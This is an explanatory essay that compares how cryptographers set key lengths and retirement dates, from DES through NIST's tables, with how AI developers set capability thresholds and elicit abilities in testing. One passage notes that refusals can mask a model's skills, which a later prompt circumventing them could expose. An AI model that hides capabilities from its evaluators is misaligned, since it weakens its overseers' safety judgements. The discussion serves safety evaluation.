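# What AI Capability Thresholds Can Learn from Cryptographic Key Lengths

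## Key lengths, capability thresholds and why both need a margin

A cryptographic key is a secret number used to encrypt and decrypt data, and its length in bits strongly affects how hard the encryption is to break. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model, such as being able to give real help with making a biological weapon, at which the model's developer has promised stronger safeguards. Cryptographers have recommended key lengths systematically since about 2000, and AI companies began publishing safety policies with thresholds in 2023. In both fields, people choose protection now that must still work years later, when their opponents will have better methods. Both therefore need a margin, which is a gap deliberately left between what an opponent can do now and what would defeat the protection.

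### Keys and brute-force search

Encryption uses an algorithm to turn a readable message into apparent nonsense. The algorithm is public, and only the key is secret. In symmetric cryptography, the sender and receiver hold the same key. Someone who intercepts the message without the key can always attempt a brute-force search, trying every possible key until the text makes sense.

A one-bit key is either 0 or 1, so an attacker has two keys to try. A two-bit key has four possible values (00, 01, 10 and 11), and a three-bit key has eight. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, because every shorter key can be extended with either a 0 or a 1. A key of k bits therefore has 2^k possible values, and an attacker trying them one by one finds the right one about halfway through on average.

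The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which dates from the 1970s, had 56-bit keys, so there were about 72 million billion possible keys. *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Smart and Thomé, 2021) recounts how the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a $200,000 machine in 1998 that could find a DES key in 22 hours. The successor to DES, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), has keys of at least 128 bits. The 72 extra bits double the number of possible keys 72 times, so a machine as fast as the one from 1998 would need something like 10^19 years to find a 128-bit key.

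Cryptographers use the same scale for all kinds of attacks. An algorithm has a security strength of k bits if the best known attack on it takes about 2^k operations. When no known attack is much better than trying every key, as with AES, the security strength is about the same as the key length. Often a better attack is known, and the strength is lower. Triple DES uses three separate DES keys, 168 bits in all, but Barker and Barker (2025) rate it at 112 bits in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They also report that advances in attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on using one number for such different algorithms. For its newer standards, NIST sorts algorithms into categories by whether an attack would take at least as much computation as breaking AES or a comparable benchmark.

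### Why 2048-bit RSA has 112 bits of strength

Symmetric encryption works only if both sides already share a key. Public-key cryptography avoids this by giving each person a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which decrypts it. In RSA, a public-key system from the late 1970s, the public key contains a large number called the modulus, which the owner made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. In "2048-bit RSA", the modulus is 2048 bits long. Anyone who can find the two primes from the modulus can work out the private key.

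An attacker can search for the smaller of a modulus's two primes instead of guessing all 2048 bits. For example, the toy modulus 3233 is 12 bits long, and there are 4,096 strings of that length. But the smaller prime must be less than the square root of 3233, which is about 57, and only 16 primes are that small. The largest of them, 53, divides 3233 to give the other prime, 61. For a 2048-bit modulus, this method reduces the search from 2^2048 to at most about 2^1024 candidates, which is still hopeless.

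Methods for factoring large numbers go much further. They collect many relations among the remainders that numbers leave when divided by the modulus, then combine these into two squares with the same remainder. Such a pair often yields a factor. Smart and Thomé trace this family of methods from the 1970s to the number field sieve, which has held the factoring records for ordinary RSA moduli since 1996.

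Allowing for such attacks, Barker and Barker put 2048-bit RSA at 112 bits of security strength and 3072-bit RSA at 128. Reaching 256 bits takes a 15,360-bit modulus. Adding 1,024 bits to a 2048-bit RSA key therefore multiplies the attacker's work by 2^16, or about 65,000, the same increase a good symmetric cipher gets from 16 more bits. Breaking a 128-bit RSA key is "an undergraduate student project", Smart and Thomé write, while a 128-bit AES key is out of reach even for a quantum computer.

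Many systems combine RSA with symmetric encryption. RSA protects the symmetric key in transit, the symmetric key encrypts the data, and the system is only as strong as the weaker of the two. A 256-bit AES key encrypted with 2048-bit RSA gives 112 bits of protection.

### What a frontier safety policy does

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models and matching safeguards to the results. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The policies differ considerably, and only nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds. Those nine use roughly the following procedure.

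1. The developer names a dangerous capability, starting from an account of how somebody could cause severe harm with a model's help. The usual three are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself.
2. It sets a threshold: how much of that ability would call for stronger safeguards. One common form is significant help to a person with only basic technical training.
3. It tests the model. The tests range from sets of expert questions to trials in which novices attempt a task with the model's help.
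4. If the model has reached the threshold, or is coming close, the developer applies safeguards. Some restrict what users can get from the model. Others protect its weights, the numbers fixed in training that amount to the model itself, so that whoever copies the file has the model.

Most of the policies also specify what happens if the safeguards are not ready. Nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

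OpenAI provided an example of the last step in September 2026, when it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company would release the model broadly but limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Elicitation

The whole procedure depends on the test, and the result depends partly on how hard the testers try to bring out everything the model can do. This effort, called elicitation, can involve prompting, tools, further training or more computation.

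Suppose a tester asks a model to multiply a hundred pairs of twelve-digit numbers and answer immediately, and it gets 40 right. When the tester lets the same model write and run a short program for each problem, it gets 99 right. (These figures are invented.) The model's weights are the same in both tests. The 59-point difference is the elicitation gain, the extra ability that better elicitation draws from a model after training. If a developer had set a threshold of 90 for this harmless skill, the model would have been far below it in the first test and above it in the second.

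Running code is one of several post-training enhancements, which are improvements made to a model after its main training run. METR also lists web search, better prompts, more computation per answer and fine-tuning, which is a short round of further training on chosen examples.

Refusals make the testing harder. Developers train models to turn down harmful requests, and a model that refuses will score badly on a test of a harmful skill even if it has the skill. Someone who later finds a prompt that gets around the refusal could then use that skill. For this reason, some developers test a version of the model that rarely refuses. By METR's count, seven of the twelve policies include an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing.

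### A minimum that has to serve for years

When cryptographers rate a system at 112 bits, they mean that the best attack they know takes about 2^112 operations. Someone may find a better attack, which would make the system easier to break than the rating implied. In *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities* (2013), Bruce Schneier repeats a saying from inside the US National Security Agency (NSA): "Cryptanalysis always gets better. It never gets worse." No discovery can make the system harder to break again, because the old attack still works.

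A model's test score is one-sided in the same way, at least if the questions were not in its training data. The tester who got 40 right answers from the model had shown that it could get at least 40, and the later 99 did not contradict that. OpenAI's policy treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Even the minimum is based on what people have done in public. Smart and Thomé distinguish academic factoring records from what a government or a criminal organisation might achieve by spending money. The academic records grew out of asking how large a number one could factor in a month on free computer time. Test teams at AI companies also have limited budgets and time, and an attacker may have more of both.

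In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public, but they said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported a statement by US agencies that the discoveries affect the security of some systems now in use. Users of those systems had been relying on strength estimates that were too high, and nobody outside a small circle could have known. NIST (2026) called it "both prudent and urgent" to re-evaluate the field's projections, given how capable AI has become as an analytic tool.

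How much such a surprise matters depends on the protection period, which is how long a secret, or a judgement that a model is safe, has to hold. A clinic might encrypt a psychiatric record in December 2026 and send it to a hospital, and the record might have to stay secret for 30 years. An eavesdropper could copy the encrypted file and store it until the 2040s before trying to break it, a tactic that cryptographers call "harvest now, decrypt later". The clinic can re-encrypt its own copy with a longer key, but this doesn't protect the copy the eavesdropper already has.

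Thirty years is not extreme. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that the NSA must keep some secrets for 75 years or more, though he is not very worried about someone reading an Amazon purchase history that far in the future.

Barker and Barker advise readers to assume that eavesdroppers kept what they intercepted, and to count back from the date they expect an algorithm to fail. If people expect an algorithm to hold until the end of 2050, they should stop using it at the end of 2040 for data that must stay secret for ten years. For data that must stay secret for 30 years, they should have stopped at the end of 2020. The clinic should therefore not use that algorithm at all, even though people expect it to hold for another 24 years.

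How long a judgement about an AI model's capabilities must hold depends on who has the model's weights. While the model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can test it again when better elicitation methods appear, add safeguards, or withdraw it. If a thief copies the weights, or the developer releases them, the developer has no control over those copies. Anyone who has one can fine-tune it and connect it to tools that did not exist at the time of the test. The judgement that the model is below a threshold must then hold for as long as somebody could do serious harm with it, and that period is harder to specify than the clinic's 30 years.

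### The parts of a margin

Longer RSA keys are slower and use more memory and bandwidth, so simply choosing an enormous key is a poor solution. Cryptographers instead forecast how attacks will improve and choose a length to match, as Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul first did systematically in 2000. This kind of margin has six parts, which we can illustrate with more invented figures for the clinic's record.

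- The unit is whatever measures attack and protection on one scale. In cryptography it is the bit of security strength, one doubling of the attacker's work. For AI models the candidates include test scores and effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms.
- The starting point is what an opponent can do today. Say that this is 2^80 operations, or 80 bits. For a model it would be the best result that testers have obtained so far.
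- The growth rate is how fast the opponent improves. Cheaper machines account for some of it: Smart and Thomé cite estimates that the cost of finding a DES key on rented computers fell from $14,700 in 2012 to $4,500 in 2018 through price cuts alone. Better methods add to that. Say that the opponent's reach doubles every 18 months.
- The protection period is the clinic's 30 years. At one doubling every 18 months, that comes to 20 more bits.
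- The reserve is an extra amount for whatever the forecast misses. With 10 bits of reserve, the record needs 80 + 20 + 10 = 110 bits of security strength.
- The retirement date is the published date after which a key length or algorithm may no longer protect new data. An algorithm with 112 bits has 2 bits to spare here, or three years of growth, so the clinic would have to stop using it for new 30-year records at the end of 2029. Standards bodies publish such dates for everyone at once. For 112 bits of strength and 2048-bit RSA, Giry (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, gives 2030 as the end date in NIST's guidance of that year.

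## How a forecast of attacks becomes a key length

In January 1996, seven cryptographers and computer scientists estimated how long symmetric keys needed to be. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie et al., 1996) recommended at least 75 bits for protecting data at that time, and at least 90 bits for new systems whose data had to stay secret for another 20 years. The question mattered commercially because US export rules generally limited mass-market software to 40-bit keys. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, supported the one-day meeting that led to the report.

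### What an attacker could afford in 1995

The group started from attackers' budgets and used chip prices to estimate how long each kind of attacker would need, on average, to find a 56-bit key, the length DES used. They then judged what key length would keep each one out.

| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a 56-bit key | Length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | $400 | 38 years | 50 bits |
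| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 19 days, or 3 hours with custom chips | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 13 hours, or 6 minutes with custom chips | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

A 75-bit key has 19 more bits than a DES key, and each extra bit doubles the search, making it 524,288 times as long. The intelligence agency would need about 70 days to find a key instead of 12 seconds. The cost of each key, spread over the life of the machine, would rise from $38 to about $19 million. The agency could recover only five keys a year, and the group wrote that its targets would have to be very valuable.

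That gave them 75 bits for 1995. For the future they used Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the computing power available for a given cost doubles every 18 months. They chose a period of 20 years because encryption equipment stays in use for a long time and the information it protects has to stay secret for a long time too. Twenty years contain a little over 13 doublings, so the group added 14 bits to get 89 and recommended 90. Rounding up required little extra computing, since encrypting with a 128-bit key takes hardly more than encrypting with a 40-bit one.

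Blaze and colleagues also applied the rule backwards in time. Subtracting 14 bits from 75 gives 61 bits for 1975, when DES was proposed with 56. Critics in the 1970s had estimated that a machine costing about $20 million could find one DES key a day. With five more bits, the same machine would have needed about a month per key, which Blaze and colleagues thought would have put the attack "just out of reach".

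These estimates cover only brute-force attacks. The group assumed that nobody would find a faster attack on the cipher, but noted that cryptographers consider this "a rash assumption". It wrote that many colleagues would recommend keys at least twice as long as brute force alone requires. The 90 bits therefore leave almost no margin against a better method of attack.

### Using DES in 1982 as the standard

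The 1996 report recommended only two key lengths, both for symmetric ciphers. Someone who needed 12 years of protection, or who used RSA, had to redo the analysis. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) replaced the two recommendations with formulas that calculate a key length from the last year of the protection period, for symmetric ciphers, RSA and several other systems. Lenstra and Verheul complained that key-length advice was scattered through the literature and vendors' manuals, and that it was often hard to tell what it was based on, apart from marketability.

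Any such formula needs a definition of "hard enough". Lenstra and Verheul rejected the option of requiring that a key be a million times harder to break than the largest key broken so far. The million is arbitrary, and they thought it naive to assume that the published record was the best anyone could do. They illustrate this with a story about Michael Wiener, one of seven people who wrote the 1996 report. In 1993 he presented a design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in 3.5 hours. Somebody at the conference praised the work and offered him a similar machine, already five years old, for 85% of the price.

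So Lenstra and Verheul instead asked users for the year until which they were willing to trust DES. Most companies had used DES and had some sense of how well it protected them. For users with no opinion, the default was 1982. The US government had introduced DES in 1977 and planned to review it every five years, so Lenstra and Verheul assumed it was good enough for commercial use at least until the first review was due.

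They did not claim that DES was unbreakable in 1982. A 1980 estimate had put the price of a machine that could find a key in two days at $50 million, which they noted some organisations could have paid. Their default is a judgement about what a business could reasonably accept. They wrote that a responsible user stops relying on a system comfortably before she believes it to be vulnerable. Any such safety margin in the method comes from the default, because the formula carries the 1982 margin forward without adding to it.

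### Two-thirds of a bit a year, plus a tenth

The next assumption is that computing power and memory per dollar double every 18 months, which adds two-thirds of a bit a year. Lenstra and Verheul preferred "per dollar" to the usual "per chip" because prices might keep falling even if chips stopped improving. They tested the rate on published designs. A $1 million version of the 1980 machine would have needed 100 days per key. Thirteen years of doublings reduce this to about 6 hours, reasonably close to the 3.5 hours for Wiener's 1993 design. The machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation built in 1998 was about 24 times slower than the rule predicted. Lenstra and Verheul attributed this to its small scale, arguing that a bigger budget would have bought disproportionately more speed.

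Attackers may also have more dollars to spend. US gross national product, unadjusted for inflation, roughly doubled every ten years, from $1,630 billion in 1975 to $4,180 billion in 1985 and $7,269 billion in 1995. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that the budgets of organisations, "including the ones breaking cryptographic keys", would grow at the same rate, which adds a tenth of a bit a year to the required key length.

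For symmetric ciphers they assumed no progress in methods at all. Nobody had found a practical attack on DES much faster than trying the keys, and if somebody found one for another cipher, they expected users to replace that cipher. With a cipher about as fast as DES, the formula is then

bits = 56 + (2/3)(year − 1982) + (year − 1982)/10

Data that must stay secret until 2026 needs protection that lasts 44 years beyond 1982. Cheaper computing adds 29.3 bits and bigger budgets add 4.4, so the total is 56 + 29.3 + 4.4 = 89.7, which rounds up to 90, the value in the paper's table. With rounding up, the formula reproduces every symmetric entry in the table except those for 2012 and 2042, where it gives a whole number and the table has one bit more.

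The table also gives the minimum cost of a one-day attack on an adequate symmetric key, which rises from $40 million in 1982 to $841 million in 2026. This cost has to rise because the assumed attacker becomes richer.

The year in the formula is the last one in which the protection must hold. For the clinic's 30-year record, that is 2056, which gives 113 bits. The table only goes to 2050. An earlier version stopped at 2040, and in slides for a talk on it, Lenstra and Verheul explained that they went that far "not because we think it's reasonable, but because people ask for it".

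The 1996 group used the same doubling time but arrived at longer keys. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes in Commercial Applications* (Lenstra and Verheul, 1999), a summary for business readers, lists 66 bits for 1995, where the 1996 report has 75. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about whom a business has to keep out. An attack can be measured in dollar-days, the price of the equipment multiplied by the number of days it runs. The intelligence agency in the 1996 report would use $300 million of equipment for 70 days to attack a 75-bit key, or 21 billion dollar-days. The 1999 table's figure for 1995 is about 98 million dollar-days, about 200 times less, which accounts for seven to eight of the nine bits.

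### From a 512-bit record to a 2236-bit modulus

RSA needs one more assumption, because factoring methods keep improving. Lenstra and Verheul listed about 15 developments since the early 1970s that had each made factoring or a closely related problem substantially easier. They judged that better methods had, in total, helped attackers about as much as faster hardware. They therefore assumed that the computation needed to factor a given modulus would halve every 18 months, on top of the gains from cheaper machines. This assumption comes closest to the difficulty with testing AI models, because a better factoring method lets the same computer do more, just as better elicitation reveals more of what the same model can do.

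They then had to estimate how much work it takes to factor a modulus of a given size. A theoretical formula describes how the work of the number field sieve, the best published method, grows as the modulus gets longer. The formula is good for comparing two sizes but not for predicting the actual work for either one. For that they needed a measured case, and they used the 512-bit modulus that researchers had factored in August 1999, which took the equivalent of about 20 years on one ordinary PC of the time.

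For 2026 the calculation runs as follows.

1. The assumptions about DES, computing power and budgets imply that an attack should take at least 1.6 × 10^13 years of work on that same 1999 PC.
2. Between 1999 and 2026 there is time for 18 halvings through better factoring methods. An attacker in 2026 would thus need only 1/262,144 of the work that the methods of 1999 required.
3. To make up for this, the modulus must be so long that the 1999 methods would have needed 262,144 times the work in step 1. That is about 2 × 10^17 times the work of the 512-bit record.
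4. According to the theoretical formula, a modulus of 2236 bits is that much harder than one of 512 bits.

To see how much the results depended on the choice of record, Lenstra and Verheul repeated the calculation starting from a 333-bit number factored in 1988 and a 429-bit number factored in 1994. The results hardly changed, which they took as support for the assumed rate of progress. This is fair support for the rate between 1988 and 1999, but it cannot test the extrapolation from 512 bits to 2236 bits.

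That step is the weaker one because the theoretical formula contains a correction that shrinks towards zero as numbers get larger, and nobody knows its exact value at practical sizes. Lenstra and Verheul left this correction out. They acknowledged that over a long range this overstates the difficulty of factoring, so their RSA keys should be slightly longer, but they called the effect minor. Smart and Thomé are less comfortable with the practice because they think a single record gives "only shallow ground" for predicting the work needed at another size, though they accept that people need some answer.

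Lenstra and Verheul also give a shorter RSA length for 2026, 1792 bits. Breaking the 2236-bit modulus takes as much computation as breaking the 90-bit symmetric key, but the computation was more expensive for factoring because it seemed to require whole PCs with plenty of memory. An attacker can search for symmetric keys with cheap special-purpose chips. Assuming a stripped-down PC cost $100, they estimated that a unit of work cost up to 2,600 times as much in factoring as in symmetric key search. Someone who wants both attacks to cost the same can therefore use the RSA length listed for eight years earlier, rounded up. They advised taking the factor of 2,600 "with a large grain of salt", because it assumed that nobody could build special-purpose factoring hardware.

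### Lenstra's simpler version of 2004

Lenstra's *Key Lengths*, a handbook chapter from 2004, keeps the 1982 standard and the 18-month doubling. It drops the assumption that attackers' budgets grow. Protection is adequate in any year, by Lenstra's new definition, if an attack would cost about 40 million dollar-days, roughly the price of breaking DES in 1982. The formula for symmetric keys loses its last term:

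bits = 56 + (2/3)(year − 1982)

For 2026 this gives 56 + 29.3 = 85.3, or 86 bits after rounding up. The earlier figure of 89.7 is higher only because it adds 4.4 bits for richer attackers. Those bits raise the required minimum cost of a one-day attack in 2026 from $40 million, under the 2004 definition, to $841 million, under the 2001 assumptions. Lenstra counts in the dollars of the year of the attack, so inflation also makes the $40 million easier to find over time.

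The RSA calculation changed more. In 2001 Lenstra and Verheul had thought it unlikely that special-purpose hardware would have a noticeable effect on RSA. By 2004 a design for such hardware had been published, and Lenstra started from it. A machine that would do the main stage of factoring a 1024-bit modulus within a year was estimated to cost at most $1 million, which he rounded to 400 million dollar-days. Cheaper hardware and better methods, each halving the cost every 18 months, together halve it every nine months. After two and a half years the cost would fall to 40 million dollar-days, so 1024-bit RSA would give adequate protection until 2006.

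For longer moduli he used two estimates of how quickly the cost rises with size, a cautious one and an optimistic one. The table compares the results with those of 2001. In the 2001 column for RSA, the lower number is for equal cost and the higher for equal computation. In the 2004 column, the higher number comes from the cautious estimate.

| Protection until | Symmetric, 2001 | Symmetric, 2004 | RSA, 2001 | RSA, 2004 |
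|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 78 | 75 | 1056–1369 | 1112–1153 |
| 2020 | 86 | 82 | 1472–1881 | 1387–1569 |
| 2030 | 93 | 88 | 2016–2493 | 1698–2064 |
| 2040 | 101 | 95 | 2656–3214 | 2048–2645 |
| 2050 | 109 | 102 | 3392–4047 | 2439–3314 |

For 2050, the longest RSA modulus in the table is two-thirds longer than the shortest, although Lenstra worked on both calculations. The symmetric key lengths differ by only seven bits, which hardly matters in practice because common ciphers already had 128-bit keys. By the 2004 formula, those keys would last until 2090, which Lenstra took to mean three decades and probably more. The choice of length matters more for RSA users, because long moduli slow their systems down. Lenstra and Verheul estimated that RSA keys meant to last until 2040 would be 9 to 27 times slower to use than 1024-bit keys, at least until faster processors made up the difference.

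Lenstra also reviewed the 1996 advice. By his formula, data that had to stay secret until 2016 needed a little under 79 bits, and 90 bits would be enough until 2033. He called the advice conservative and said people could follow it "without hesitation".

### Arguing with the assumptions

Lenstra and Verheul did not expect everyone to accept their default settings, and they explained how to change them. For example, a company that had trusted DES until 1995, 13 years longer than the default assumes, was content with less protection. If it needed keys that would last until 2005, it could subtract those 13 years and use the symmetric key length for 1992, which is 64 bits instead of 74. For RSA, they gave a different shift, which leads to 879 bits instead of 1149. Giry runs an online calculator that lets users change the parameters.

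Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each affects the key length. With the default settings, 2026 requires 90 bits. The requirement falls to 84 bits if DES was adequate until 1990 rather than 1982, and to 86 if budgets don't grow. It falls to 83 if computing power per dollar doubles every 24 months, and rises to 105 if it doubles every 12 months. Over the 44 years from 1982, the doubling time has the largest effect of these three assumptions. Lenstra and Verheul singled out the 1982 date as debatable, but they also expected disagreement about the growth rates. They had heard both that Moore's law would end around 2012 and that it was too pessimistic for big machines, and they described their settings as a reasonable compromise.

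They had also committed to fixing the assumptions, collecting the data and then computing the lengths. They deliberately left out a further step, which their slides describe as tweaking the hypotheses "until the results look generally acceptable". They printed the results unrounded, 2236 rather than 2240 or 2304, though they agreed that this suggests a precision the numbers don't have. Rounding up would have lengthened the RSA keys, and they worried that readers would see this as bias against RSA.

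*A Cost-Based Security Analysis of Symmetric and Asymmetric Key Lengths* (Silverman, 2000) is a bulletin from RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company that sold RSA products. Silverman understood Lenstra and Verheul to be saying that 1024-bit RSA would be safe only until 2002, and called the conclusion "baffling". He asked, in effect, how one could assume that DES was vulnerable in 1982 when nobody had publicly broken it until 1997. Lenstra and Verheul reject this reading in the journal version of their paper, revised in February 2001. The year 1982 is when a cautious business might have stopped trusting DES, not when DES became breakable. Their table implies that until 2002, 1024-bit RSA would be about as hard to break as DES had been in 1982.

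Silverman's other, more fundamental objection was that factoring needs memory as well as processor time. He estimated that factoring a 1024-bit modulus would require about 170 gigabytes on each of many machines, at a time when PCs had a fraction of a gigabyte. For an attacker with $10 million to spend, he judged an 80-bit symmetric key to be as strong as 760-bit RSA, rather than the customary 1024-bit. He expected 1024-bit keys to be safe for at least 20 years, unless somebody found a new factoring algorithm.

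Both sides knew that memory was an obstacle, but they disagreed about whether a defender may count on an obstacle that exists today. Lenstra and Verheul called it "wishful thinking" to base security on something that happens to look like a problem at the moment. The $1 million design that Lenstra used in 2004 supports their caution, as it suggested a way around much of the difficulty within about three years. It supports it only partly because, as Smart and Thomé note, nobody built the machine.

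Silverman's employer had an interest in shorter RSA keys, but his argument did not depend on readers trusting him. He could dispute the date for DES and the treatment of memory, substitute his own assumptions and publish a different answer. If the recommendation had been only "1024 bits", critics could have disputed nothing but the number.

### What they could not forecast

Lenstra and Verheul wrote that a "single bright idea" could make any popular system much weaker than expected, or worthless. This had happened to a family of public-key systems in the 1980s. They considered only systems for which experts thought such a breakthrough unlikely, and assumed that progress would continue at about the pace of 1970 to 1999. They could not know what people had already discovered in secret. They left out quantum computers because it was unclear whether anyone could build one, but stated that a large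 enough one would break every public-key system in the paper.

Attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer public-key method, were especially hard for them to forecast. Nobody had made much progress against well-chosen curves, but many researchers thought the method too new to trust fully. So the table has two columns for it. For 2026, it lists 170 bits if attacks do not improve and 205 if they improve as steadily as factoring had. Readers could choose a value in between. Lenstra and Verheul took no side, though they feared that any new insight into attacking these curves might weaken them so badly that 35 more bits would not help.

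The guidelines carry a stronger disclaimer than most. They no longer hold if there is "off-the-chart" progress in mathematics or computing, and at least one of the two people who wrote them considered it irresponsible to rely on any current system for the long term without strong physical protection of all keys, even public ones.

In 2004 Lenstra dismissed predictions of security more than a few decades ahead as wishful thinking. He also noted that Moore's law may partly fulfil itself because chip makers plan around it, whereas nothing comparable keeps the discovery of new attacks on schedule. He still projected the past rate of discovery forward, because he said he expected no significant change in the worldwide community of researchers who look for attacks. That premise is now in doubt, since Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in working cryptography in 2026 while testing unreleased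 models. If AI systems do a growing share of the search, a rate based on the work of human mathematicians between 1970 and 1999 could be much too slow.

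## The tables and retirement dates of the standards bodies

Most organisations take key lengths from a standards body's table instead of calculating them from a formula, and so accept that body's assumptions. The best-known table is in SP 800-57, NIST's guidance on managing keys, which first appeared in 2005. NIST writes it for US federal agencies, but other organisations can follow it. NIST sorts algorithms into five security strengths (80, 112, 128, 192 and 256 bits), whereas Lenstra and Verheul calculated a separate key length for every year.

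### How to read the NIST table

Each row of the table has a period of use and contains keys that NIST considers about equally hard to break. Giry reproduces the 2020 edition, which has these three rows at the lower end.

| Security strength | Symmetric cipher | RSA modulus | Elliptic-curve key | May protect new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | Two-key Triple DES | 1024 bits | 160 bits | No longer |
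| 112 bits | Three-key Triple DES | 2048 bits | 224 bits | Through 2030 |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3072 bits | 256 bits | Through 2030 and beyond |

Like the 128-bit level, the levels of 192 and 256 bits have no end date.

To use the table, an agency picks a level that will still be valid when its data stops being sensitive, and takes all its keys from that row or a stronger one. Barker and Roginsky (2019), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, warned that 112 bits were not enough for data that needs 15 years of protection. Because the 112-bit level retires at the end of 2030, it had been too weak for such data since the end of 2015, although agencies could keep using it for short-lived data until the retirement date.

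### One end date, very different margins

Because NIST has only five levels, users must round up, which adds a margin. Lenstra and Verheul's formula requires 90 bits for a symmetric key in 2026. NIST has no level at 90, so the user must go up to 112, and the 22 extra bits multiply the attacker's work by about four million. In practice the jump is to 128 bits, the smallest AES key size, because NIST no longer lets agencies encrypt new data with Triple DES, which provides 112 bits.

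NIST's end date adds more safety margin. A symmetric key with 112 bits of strength would be adequate until 2055 under the 2001 formula and until 2066 under Lenstra's simpler 2004 version, but NIST retires it at the end of 2030, at least 25 years earlier.

RSA users get almost none of this. By the 2001 calculation, 2048-bit RSA is adequate until about 2023 if breaking it must take as much computation as breaking the symmetric key, and until about 2030 if the two attacks only have to cost the same. Lenstra's cautious estimate from 2004 is about 2030, and his optimistic one is 2040. Two of these four dates fall almost exactly on NIST's end date.

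The same row can be 25 years early for one algorithm and just in time for another because NIST's ratings describe the best attack known today. Lenstra and Verheul lengthened their moduli to allow for better factoring methods. NIST's RSA lengths include no such allowance, so any progress in factoring uses up part of the time before the end date. A model's test score also doesn't allow for better elicitation, so the allowance has to be made another way, such as with an expiry date.

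RSA users may still have some safety margin that the table does not show, because the ratings are based on the number of operations an attack takes and leave out the cost of memory. If Silverman was right about that cost, NIST's RSA keys are longer than they need to be, though Lenstra and Verheul would not have relied on that margin.

### What five bodies recommended for 2026

Giry also compares the recommendations of several bodies. The table gives their minimum key lengths for 2026 in bits. Some of the editions are old. The French agency ANSSI published its edition in 2014, and the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, published its own in 2020. ECRYPT is a series of European research projects on cryptology.

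| Body and edition | Symmetric | RSA | Elliptic curve | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2020 | 112 | 2048 | 224 | 2019–2030 |
| ANSSI, 2014 | 128 | 2048 | 256 | 2021–2030 |
| BSI, 2020 | 128 | 3000 | 250 | 2023–2026 |
| ECRYPT, 2018 | 128 | 3072 | 256 | 2018–2028 |
| NSA, 2016 | 256 | 3072 | 384 | No end date |

The spread probably exists because the five were writing for different users. NIST sets a minimum for everything federal agencies still run, including old equipment. ECRYPT advises people building new systems with a long life, and Giry describes its advice as "rather conservative". Different views about factoring probably explain little of the spread, because all five had access to the published attacks.

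ANSSI combined 128-bit symmetric keys with 2048-bit RSA, which NIST rates at 112 bits. Where the RSA key protects the symmetric key, the symmetric key's 16 extra bits add no security, though they also require almost no extra computation. The gap is wider in the NSA's row, which lists a 256-bit symmetric key with elliptic curves that NIST rates at 192 bits and RSA that it rates at 128. Both agencies put the largest margin in the symmetric key, where extra strength requires the least computation.

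The BSI relied more on dates. Its 2020 edition made no recommendation beyond 2026, so the BSI had to forecast only six years ahead and could correct a mistake in the next edition. The BSI also raised the RSA minimum from 2000 to 3000 bits in 2023, eight years before NIST planned to ask for 3072, though Giry notes that it accepted 2000-bit keys throughout 2023 as a transitional measure.

ECRYPT has a second set of lengths for data that must stay secret for 30 to 50 years, with 256 bits for symmetric keys and 15,360 for RSA. Lenstra and Verheul's formula gives a symmetric key length of 122 bits for 2068, the last year of that period. The 256-bit minimum is so much higher that it hardly matters whether computing power doubles every 12 months or every 24. But a 15,360-bit RSA modulus is five times as long as a 3072-bit one, and few RSA users would accept that for everyday traffic.

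Giry's comparison gives no 2026 figure for RFC 3766, an internet guide that Orman and Hoffman wrote in 2004. The guide explains how strong a public key must be to protect a given symmetric key. Readers can use it to choose a modulus for a given strength, but they must decide separately how much strength their data needs and for how long.

### From acceptable to disallowed

NIST publishes the retirement schedule in a separate document, SP 800-131A, which gives every algorithm and key length a status. In the 2019 edition, Barker and Roginsky define four statuses.

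- **Acceptable:** NIST knows of no security risk if people use the algorithm as directed.
- **Deprecated:** people may still use it, but they must accept some risk.
- **Disallowed:** nobody may use it to protect new data.
- **Legacy use:** people may use it only on data that somebody protected earlier, for example to decrypt an old file.

NIST usually lets agencies keep decrypting with an algorithm it has disallowed for encrypting, a status called legacy use, because otherwise they could not open their own archives. In a draft revision of *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, Barker and Roginsky (2024) advise that data encrypted with such an algorithm should by default be treated as if it were unencrypted. They also explain why legacy use is worse for secrets than for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. A recipient can refuse to trust a signature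 from a weak key, but the owner of a weakly encrypted secret cannot remove the risk by not decrypting it, because an eavesdropper may already have a copy.

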